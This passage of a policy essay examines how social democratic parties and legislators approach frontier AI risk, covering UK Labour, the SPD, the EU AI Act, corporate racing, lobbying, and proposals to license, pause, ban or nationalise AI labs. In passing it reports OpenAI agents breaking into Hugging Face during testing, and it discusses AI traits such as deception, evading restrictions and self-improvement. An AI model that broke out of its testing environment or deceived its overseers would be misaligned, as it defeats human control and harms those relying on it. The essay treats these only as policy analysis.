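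This is Cullerne Bown's interpretation, and the sequence of events doesn't prove it. A government desperate for growth might have made the same appointments without any lobbying. The theory also fits competition and copyright better than it fits frontier AI. Cullerne Bown writes that Kyle planned only to give legal force to a voluntary safety regime that Big Tech had already embraced, so it isn't obvious why people friendly to the industry would have blocked the bill. The companies may have liked the regime because it was voluntary, but he offers no evidence that they blocked the bill. Labour still had no bill after Starmer left office and Kyle left the technology brief.

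Others in the party share his worry about power. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, in *Rita Hinden Memorial Lecture*, a September 2025 speech that Renewal also published, argued that big technology companies had fused economic and political power. She said many social democratic politicians of her generation "do not find it easy to adapt". Dodds praised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for opposing deregulation that would make AI less safe, but she spent much longer on social media algorithms, disinformation and election law. Those subjects are pressing for a party facing Nigel Farage's populist right, which may explain why alarm about technology companies within Labour doesn't automatically lead to pressure for a law on frontier models.

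LabourList's April 2026 article rejected the idea that AI is fancy autocomplete and said the left should take extreme risks seriously. But it took a different view of American companies, and warned Labour not to import the politics of Bernie Sanders. It argued that if Britain limited AI development or shut out the big companies, its voice would become "irrelevant in DC and San Francisco", where people were deciding the technology's future. It said Labour should instead shape AI by redistributing the gains, giving companies incentives to reduce their climate footprint and protecting workers from shocks.

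This argument is weak because shaping a technology requires leverage, and the article is vague about where Britain would get it. The obvious source is the AI Security Institute, because companies value its tests. Yet Narayan told Parliament that it took weeks of talks with the labs and the American government, including a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland, to "retain" the institute's access to new models before release. The talks succeeded, and the institute's scientists were soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain would have needed less diplomacy if it had a legal right to test the models, though it might also have had more trouble getting them.

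### The SPD and the German left

The evidence from Germany is often a single sentence in a party manifesto. Kayser-Bril reports in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that the SPD's 2024 manifesto said productivity gains from digital technology should lead to shorter working hours, but that the sentence did not appear in its 2025 platform. Die Linke, a party to the SPD's left, did campaign in 2025 for the benefits of AI and robotics to be "shared fairly", but only at the very end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, an elected official from the party, explained that discrimination and surveillance by algorithms were more tangible to voters. He added that the party had also begun to look at ownership and power in the past two years.

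The omission of one sentence is weak evidence, because Kayser-Bril doesn't explain it and parties drop promises for many reasons, including lack of space. The promise was also about who benefits from automation, so the SPD could have kept it and still ignored the danger of losing control of AI.

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, asked why left-wing parties have so few positive visions of AI. In their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, the academics Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams urged the left to embrace full automation and a basic income. Generative AI looks like the technology they were waiting for. Williams told Kayser-Bril that the plan would require public control of AI, presumably through the state. Kayser-Bril thinks this is less radical than it sounds, since European states ran radio and television for decades.

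But Kayser-Bril says there is ample evidence that generative AI can't replace people on any meaningful scale, and points to European statistics showing that productivity rose until 2020 and has fallen since. The statistics don't show this, because the fall began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. His other argument is stronger. He and the people he interviewed see the industry as a financial enterprise first, whose gains come with its harms, so a party can't simply promise voters the gains. He suggests that public ownership of AI might be more like owning a nuclear power station's waste than owning the station.

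### The European Parliament and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main counter-example to the charge that social democrats have engaged little with AI safety. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and barely covered general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats, the European Parliament's social democratic group, led the Parliament's work on the Act with Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, the Parliament adopted a version that put duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

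The duties were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Germany's chancellor was Olaf Scholz of the SPD, although his coalition partners ran the ministries most involved. Spain's Socialist-led government chaired the talks for the member states, and that December it reached a deal with Benifei and Tudorache that kept binding rules. Social democrats were therefore on both sides of the argument, and those with a national AI company to protect were on the side of weaker rules.

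Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act, which became law two years before the Hugging Face break-in, lists concerns of AI safety in its preamble: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

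Benifei's group shares credit for the Act with the liberals, Greens and most of the centre-right, who also voted for it. The group has defended the law since. In March 2025 Benifei and other negotiators warned the Commission not to let an official code of practice make some risk assessments voluntary. The Socialists and Democrats also criticised the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, in some cases by 16 months. That dispute was mostly about software that affects people's jobs, credit and benefits. The proposed delay left the duties on general-purpose models in place. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

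### Why governing parties have been cautious

Growth is the reason ministers and their critics mention most. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, a speaker blamed "regulatory squeamishness" on Britain's fear of impeding growth and its belief that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

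This fits Labour's behaviour under Starmer, who had staked his government on growth. But it is a poor reason for dropping this promise, because a law on a handful of model developers would apply to almost no British businesses. The committee argues that safety rules would help growth, since people won't use AI they don't trust, and Narayan has told MPs much the same, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A focus on growth also doesn't explain the past few months well, because Burnham put the cost of living, regional power and social care first, and his government was still reluctant to write a frontier AI bill.

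Dependence on foreign companies explains more. The most capable models available in Britain come from American and Chinese companies, which may delay releases in a small market that makes demands of them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith takes this as a warning against regulation, but ministers worried about regulating could as easily find it reassuring. Britain's figure was 7 percent without any frontier AI law, so even if EU regulation caused the whole difference, it affected only four releases in a hundred. The harm depends on which four, since losing early access to the best model for finding security flaws would matter far more than losing a video generator.

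The EU can also take the risk because no AI company wants to lose access to its roughly 450 million people. Britain has fewer than 70 million. This difference may best explain why the Socialists and Democrats could legislate while Labour hesitated, and why Burnham is now looking for an agreement through the G20.

Dependence hasn't stopped Labour from confronting American companies over other issues. Narayan boasts of banning AI tools that make intimate images of women without their consent, of standing up to "the richest man in the world", and of announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Cullerne Bown cites Australia, which passed one law to make Big Tech pay for news and another to keep children off social media, and says the companies' dire warnings did not come true. A Labor government passed only the second law. These disputes were over harms that parents could see. Australia's Labor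 government was more timid about AI, and in December 2025 it set aside its plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. Perhaps governments will confront American technology companies when voters are already angry, and frontier AI didn't anger many British voters until the summer of 2026.

Lack of expertise is the least convincing explanation for why Britain has no AI law. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Narayan reports that government teams have also used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments. Few governments are better equipped to write rules for frontier models. The rest of the state has less expertise, and breaking up a department during the argument is unlikely to have helped. Cullerne Bown complains that Labour's politicians grew up when the state left industry alone and never learned to deal with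 it directly. That could make ministers slow to use the knowledge they have.

The institute's skill may have made the law seem less urgent, since ministers can point to its work when asked about the bill. A minister quoted in oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* said officials still prefer to regulate AI "at the point of use", through each industry's regulator. In his October speech, Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectors of 1833. He said there were only four of them for thousands of mills, but that they followed earlier laws that had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Britain now has the experts but lacks the law. The institute has about 25 times as many experts as there were inspectors, but until Parliament acts it needs an AI company's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas the inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill.

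## How does corporate power make AI more dangerous?

Häggström argues, without mentioning companies, that AI could take control from humans. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be dangerous whoever built it. Left-wing critics argue that AI companies increase this danger, because competition makes them move faster than is safe, and their money and importance discourage governments from stopping them. Some also fear that AI will eventually leave workers and taxpayers with too little bargaining power to object.

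### Why each company cuts corners

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), the Jacobin cover story, argued that companies in pursuit of profit would keep "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". To externalise a risk is to take it for your own benefit while other people suffer the harm if things go wrong. Lovely headed this part of the article "Capitalism Makes It Worse". An example with invented figures shows how capitalism could make AI more dangerous even if everyone in the industry wants it to be safe.

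Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release rival models into a market worth $12 billion. Thorough safety testing would cost each of them $1 billion and take a few months. If both test, or both skip the tests, they share the market equally. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and takes $10 billion, leaving $2 billion for the other. But each company that skips the tests makes a serious accident more likely. On average, this added risk costs A and B $2 billion each, because an accident would frighten customers away from both, and it costs everyone else $20 billion.

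| Results in $ billion | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 5, B 5, outsiders 0 | A −1, B 8, outsiders −20 |
| **A skips the tests** | A 8, B −1, outsiders −20 | A 2, B 2, outsiders −40 |

A is $3 billion better off if it skips the tests, whatever B does. It earns $8 billion instead of $5 billion if B tests, and $2 billion instead of losing $1 billion if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both skip the tests and earn $2 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies are $6 billion worse off between them, but people outside the industry have lost $40 billion and had no say in the decision.

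The companies could avoid this outcome by agreeing to test, or a government could fine any company that didn't. In this example a fine of just over $3 billion would be enough, which is far less than the harm it would prevent. An agreement is less reliable because the companies will only want one if accidents are costly to them. If accidents hurt only outsiders, each company would earn $6 billion when both skipped the tests and $5 billion when both did them, so neither would have any reason to agree, and outsiders would still lose $40 billion.

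Real companies compete year after year, so each could in principle punish a rival for cutting corners. But they can't easily see how much testing their rivals do. And a company that expects to automate AI research first may think this will put it ahead for good, so it has little reason to fear being punished later.

Lovely's best evidence is Google's response to OpenAI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red", reconsidered how much risk it would accept and hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, in early 2023, although employees opposed the release and had called Bard "a pathological liar". Bard did little harm, but competition had led one of the richest companies in the world to override internal objections when it could have afforded to wait.

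OpenAI's founders tried to protect it from this kind of pressure by putting it under a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and to every employee, and most of the staff threatened to accept. The dismissal had disrupted a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Within a week Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Lovely notes that the board had acted out of general distrust of Altman, so investors did not overrule a decision about safety. But a board that did make a decision about safety would face the same investors and staff.

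People in the industry now acknowledge the competitive pressure themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse.

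Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement to give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding to slow down by itself, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company has an incentive not to.

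AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, take an anti-monopoly position and call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning.

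The race could be real and the suspicion could still be justified. A joint slowdown would protect outsiders in the example, but companies that can agree on when to release models might also agree on prices, or on standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. That risk is a good reason for a government to set the terms of the slowdown, but it doesn't justify letting the race continue.

Companies do sometimes slow down on their own. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The simplest version of the theory doesn't predict this, though six weeks is short and a company in the lead can pause more easily than one that is behind. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. That might work for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that leaks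 their files, but it is less likely to work for a small chance of catastrophe, because most of the victims wouldn't be customers.

### Influence over the rules

Since a fine would solve the problem in the example, it matters whether companies can prevent one. Companies that expected accidents to hurt them should want the fine, because it would raise their profits from $2 billion to $5 billion each. A company might oppose it if it thought the danger was small, or if it expected nearly all the harm to fall on other people. Altman has argued both for and against regulation. Lovely reports that he urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, threatened to leave the European Union if its rules were too onerous, quickly withdrew the threat, and said in November that current models didn't need "heavy regulation".

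The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI has strengthened the companies that already dominated technology. The industry's preferred method, training ever larger models on ever more data, favours whoever owns the most computers and data. OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to disrupt the market, but OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft for backing, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. According to the institute, the industry also uses the threat of Chinese competition to win public money and avoid scrutiny, and presents regulation as an obstacle to innovation.

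Parts of *Artificial Power* are out of date. The institute wrote that no profitable uses of AI were "even on the horizon", but by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, as Karpf notes, although it lost money in the next quarter. The institute also wrote that its argument holds whether or not the technology works well. I think that is right, though the argument is stronger if the technology does work well.

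In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester. The machine was very productive but too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. About 32,000 jobs disappeared. The harvester concentrated the industry in a few hands while working as intended. Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, thinks AI could do the same to a whole economy.

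The industry's spending on lobbying is rising quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the American watchdog group POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI and Anthropic had set a record of $3.17 million between them in the previous quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

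These totals don't measure how much the companies spent fighting safety rules, because they also cover other subjects and, as POGO notes, some of the companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money" is against regulation.

The sums spent on lobbying are also small. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 2,000 times what all three companies spent on lobbying. By September, the three had spent less than a fiftieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, though most of that money was for research. AI companies and investors have put far more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at over $180 million.

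A law that lobbying had weakened or stopped would be better evidence. Lovely cites an investigation that found Microsoft was influential in a campaign to keep models like ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act, but that campaign failed. The Trump administration's hostility to the antitrust exemption also suggests that the companies don't always get what they want.

AI companies may gain more from governments' hopes for AI than from lobbying. A minister who believes that the economy and the armed forces need these companies will hesitate to fine them, even without lobbying. This fits the case of Britain, where the government needed weeks of diplomacy to keep its early access to American models. It also fits AI Now's argument about China better than the spending figures do.

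### If the state stops needing its workers

Bregman argues that ordinary people won a political voice by supplying the money and soldiers that rulers have always needed. He holds that the slogan "no taxation without representation" is also true in reverse, and that there is "no representation without taxation." If machines did most of the work and the fighting, rulers would depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to give them a voice.

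*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government funded by oil doesn't need an educated population to tax, so it has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine think advanced AI would give every government and large employer the same incentive. Companies wouldn't pay good wages for work that machines did more cheaply, and governments would get no return on training people nobody would hire.

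They suggest looking for signs of this in government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If other rich countries came to depend on corporate taxes as oil states depend on oil, the curse would be taking hold.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that a government can escape the resource curse. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources, just over $8,000 a head. Both were autocracies that had been very poor in the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists explain the difference partly by how much each ruler had to fear a revolt. Norway did better than both, and has saved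 more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil.

Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it. The comparison should still give social democrats some hope, because the countries where they win elections were mostly stable democracies before AI. But oil didn't replace Norwegian workers, who kept earning wages, paying taxes and threatening to strike. AI might leave workers unable to do any of these.

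In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford discussion paper, the economist Carvalho (2025) follows this idea to its worst conclusion, a "tail risk" that is unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and the state makes them part of its security apparatus because AI has military uses. They can then punish a country or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. Once machines can replace workers and soldiers, the rich no longer depend on everyone else, so they have no reason to keep funding schools or to support a basic income. People also stop learning to do what machines can do, which makes them even easier to replace.

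Carvalho thinks that rule by an AI oligarchy "may not be much better than AI Armageddon", and compares his scenario to what colonialism did to indigenous societies. But he acknowledges that the first part of the scenario requires AI to stay expensive and hard to copy, because cheap models would let competitors catch up. People would also still have the vote after losing the power to strike. To abandon everyone else in a democracy, the elite would have to win elections while acting against the majority's interests, or stop holding elections. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the kind of political influence AI Now describes, and on much more of it than the companies have shown so far.

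The threat to public revenue is less speculative. Butterick points out that the United States got 48 percent of its federal revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes in 2023, and much of that came from wages. In an economy with an output of 100, workers might earn 60 and pay 35 percent in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15 percent. If AI cut workers' earnings to 40 and raised profits by 20, and companies booked half of that increase abroad tax-free, tax revenue would fall from 27 to 21.5.

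| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 35% of 60 = 21 | 35% of 40 = 14 |
| Tax on profits booked at home | 15% of 40 = 6 | 15% of 50 = 7.5 |
| Tax on profits booked abroad | 0 | 0% of 10 = 0 |
| **Total revenue** | **27** | **21.5** |

The government has lost a fifth of its revenue although output hasn't changed. If wages and profits kept their new shares, output would have to grow by about 26 percent to bring revenue back to 27 (27 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 1.26). At 2 percent a year that would take between eleven and twelve years, and more people would need help from the state in the meantime.

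Tax havens cause only a small part of this loss. If companies had booked all their profits at home, revenue would have been 23, so 4 of the missing 5.5 was lost because profits are taxed less than wages. The government could fill the gap immediately by raising its tax on profits from 15 to 26 percent, provided that companies didn't respond by booking more profits abroad. But wages would then supply only 52 percent of its revenue, down from 78 percent at the start, so the government would depend much less on its workers. Higher taxes on profits can therefore fund the welfare state without restoring the bargain that Bregman describes.

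Workers' bargaining power also matters for safety. Hollywood's writers could demand limits on AI in 2023 because the studios still needed them. A strike would have achieved little if a model could already write the scripts. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's decision in a few days by threatening to leave, and they could use the same threat to stop a dangerous project. That threat will weaken as AI takes over more of their work. In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely now puts the replacement of human labour at the centre of his case and calls the project "an inequality engine".

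### What would remain without the companies

Governments can race too. The same reasoning applies if A and B are the United States and China competing for military advantage instead of profit, except that no higher government can fine them. *Pacing the Frontier*, which the employees signed, names countries alongside companies for this reason. The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear warheads without pressure from shareholders, and the state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl.

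Lovely anticipated the objection that China would overtake a cautious America. He cited a 2023 article for which Chinese researchers were interviewed, and they thought China was at least two to three years behind. The article argued that China's progress relied heavily on adapting foreign research, so an American slowdown would probably slow China too. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, which weakens the argument, though China would still have less to adapt if American companies slowed down.

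A publicly owned model could also be misaligned, because engineers at a state laboratory would train it by much the same methods, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that those methods produce the intended goals. The laboratory might give the engineers more time to test the model, which could be very valuable, but they would still have to solve the same problem.

Breaking up the largest AI companies might reduce their political influence but make the race between them worse. A company with no rivals would have far more power over governments, but little reason to hurry. Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one fails to test its models properly. If each company has a 90 percent chance of doing so, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two companies but only about 35 percent with ten. Inspectors would also find two companies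 easier to watch than ten.

Lovely's heading, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", is easier to defend than the cover story's closing claim that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity". If governments curbed the companies' power, we could expect fewer rushed releases, less resistance to safety laws and a more secure tax base. But terrorists could still use models they had already downloaded, rival states would still compete, and alignment would still be unsolved. Citizens might even have a new reason to worry if a government ran the most powerful AI itself, because it would need their work and taxes even less than a government that had to tax a private company. Drago and Laine's examples of the resource curse, from Equatorial Guinea to Saudi Arabia, are all governments.

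## Should frontier AI be licensed, paused, banned or nationalised?

A government that wanted to stop AI companies racing each other could license them, make them pause, ban the most dangerous systems or take the companies over. It could also combine these options, as Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does with a ban, a pause and a form of licensing. But the options differ in who they put in charge and how they end.

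| | What triggers it | Who decides | How the state enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | A model's size or abilities | A regulator, using independent tests | Fines, loss of the licence, lawsuits by victims | Congress repeals the law or lets it lapse |
| **Pause** | Usually, training above a set size | Congress, or a regulator it creates | Orders to stop, fines, inspections | A date, or a condition such as new safety rules |
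| **Sanders–Casar ban** | Superintelligence, or a trait that could lead to it | A new federal department and the courts | Prison, forced dissolution of companies | Nothing, though the pause that comes with it is temporary |
| **Nationalisation** | An Act of Congress | Officials inside the labs, or the head of a public laboratory | Direct command or ownership | Congress returns the work to private companies |

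### Licences and lawsuits

Licensing AI would work much like approving a medicine, where the manufacturer has to submit test results before selling it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a version in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Companies would have to put any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation, so politicians outside the left have considered that idea too.

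The minimum fine of $1 million a day is too small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so the fine would cost it roughly half a percent of its sales. A regulator would need the power to impose far larger fines or withdraw a licence.

Liability, which lets victims sue a company for the harm it causes, can also change the company's incentives. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test their models, each gained $3 billion by skipping the tests and exposed outsiders to an average of $20 billion in harm. A company that had to pay for that harm would run the tests.

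But liability only works if the company can pay. Suppose the $20 billion represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 trillion disaster. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone, so skipping the tests would cost it only $1 billion on average, less than the $3 billion it gains. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is useful against ordinary accidents, but preventing a catastrophe requires checking the model beforehand.

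That check has to come early, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a licence that covered only public release would not have stopped them. Independent testers have recently begun to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic lets these testers in voluntarily, but a licensing law could give them a right to enter, and a company that refused them would have to stop work.

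### What should end a pause?

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs in 2023 to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. The six-month minimum was also arbitrary, because the labs could have resumed when it ended whether or not anyone had made their models safer.

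In 2025, Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and a broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely. Sanders's March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, refers to these conditions in its findings. The conditions address what matters more directly than a fixed end date would. But scientists who disagree this much may never reach a consensus, and the call did not specify who would decide when they had reached one.

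The Sanders–Casar Act would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This bureaucratic condition is easier to check than a scientific consensus, but the department could meet it without anybody learning how to control a dangerous model.

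The condition also gives politicians odd incentives. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but Republican senators who wanted to weaken it held up its director's confirmation until 2013. Under the Sanders–Casar Act, senators who liked the pause could use the same tactic to prolong it, while a president who disliked it could end it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules.

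The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it lets a company that crosses it continue under stricter rules, while the Sanders–Casar Act would make the company stop. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about twice that much computation in 2023, so the pause would cover practically every new frontier model.

A fixed limit on computation goes out of date, however. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, so it would fall below the limit while being just as dangerous. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit or directly assess what models can do, as the rest of the Sanders–Casar Act attempts to do.

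### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced the legislation on 3 September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026). He and Casar introduced the bill, S. 5493, twenty days later.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition in between. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the announcement, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Walker reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, OpenAI had just released a system that the bill's sponsors wanted to ban.

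The text they introduced is narrower. Stan reports that, under this text, a system counts as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first test depends on which humans it refers to. Today's frontier models may already be close to beating the average adult at most mental tasks, though doing so would fall well short of superintelligence as usually defined. Unless the law specified which humans it meant, a company couldn't know whether it was breaking the law.

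The second test has a different problem, because nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system could overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also bans "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies couldn't use such a system internally.

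*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the new department would have a seat in the Cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Companies would have to submit their plans before they developed an advanced system and get approval before they released it. They would also need a federal charter, which would in effect be a licence. The department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

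Cappelletti reports that people who broke the law could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which the trade publication MeriTalk explains as forcibly dissolving a company and revoking its charter. A large AI company could absorb almost any fine, but its executives and investors would probably take these penalties seriously.

### Would the Act criminalise existing AI?

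Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the Act would outlaw systems that companies already use. The sponsors' statements support this reading. When they announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on their list of banned traits. The ban on deception may reach further, to poker programs that bluff human opponents.

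Reason is right about frontier models on this point, because the provision it describes is a prohibition and a court would go by the text of the Act. According to Roll Call, Casar himself drew reporters' attention to the ban on systems that display these traits. Stan gives a milder reading, describing self-modification, which appears in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as a warning sign to watch for.

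The word "criminalise" is less accurate for people who only use AI models. *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet is hardly doing that, but a lab's executives, who have read the safety tests on their own models, might be.

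Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is a weak objection to a law meant to prevent catastrophes. Governments punish people for keeping explosives without a licence even if nothing has exploded, and a ban on superintelligence that took effect only after someone had built it would come too late.

A more serious problem is that the permanent ban undermines the temporary pause, which makes the bill much more drastic than its title suggests. Companies are supposed to resume work on advanced AI once the department has set its rules and given them charters. But frontier companies will have little to resume if they can never have a model that speeds up AI research or breaks into computers. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the permanent ban to superintelligence itself and requiring a federal review of models with these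 traits, after which the department could refuse permission.

In November, Casar proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process of AI building better AI. A day before he posted "Ban RSI", METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason reports that Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement might even win some Republican votes.

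This would target the process that worries many researchers most, but it would need a good definition. The existing bill uses the term once without defining it, and a programmer at a lab who asks a model to fix a bug is already using AI to build better AI. A law could instead limit how much of the research AI leads. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a regulator would need a measure the company couldn't adjust in its own favour.

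### Nationalisation

Some on the left think even a strict regulator would leave too much to the companies. In the mildest form of nationalisation, the state would treat AI labs somewhat like weapons contractors. Government officials would work inside them and could stop anything they judged dangerous, but the companies would stay privately owned and keep their profits. In the strongest form, only one public laboratory could develop frontier AI, and its charter would require it to serve the public.

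Supporters of nationalisation argue that it would end the commercial race within the United States and make it easier to negotiate with China, because a government that controls its labs can keep a promise to slow them down. This is a real advantage, but a regulator with the power to halt training would have much of it too.

A president probably couldn't nationalise the labs without an act of Congress. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The constitution would also require the government to compensate the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies.

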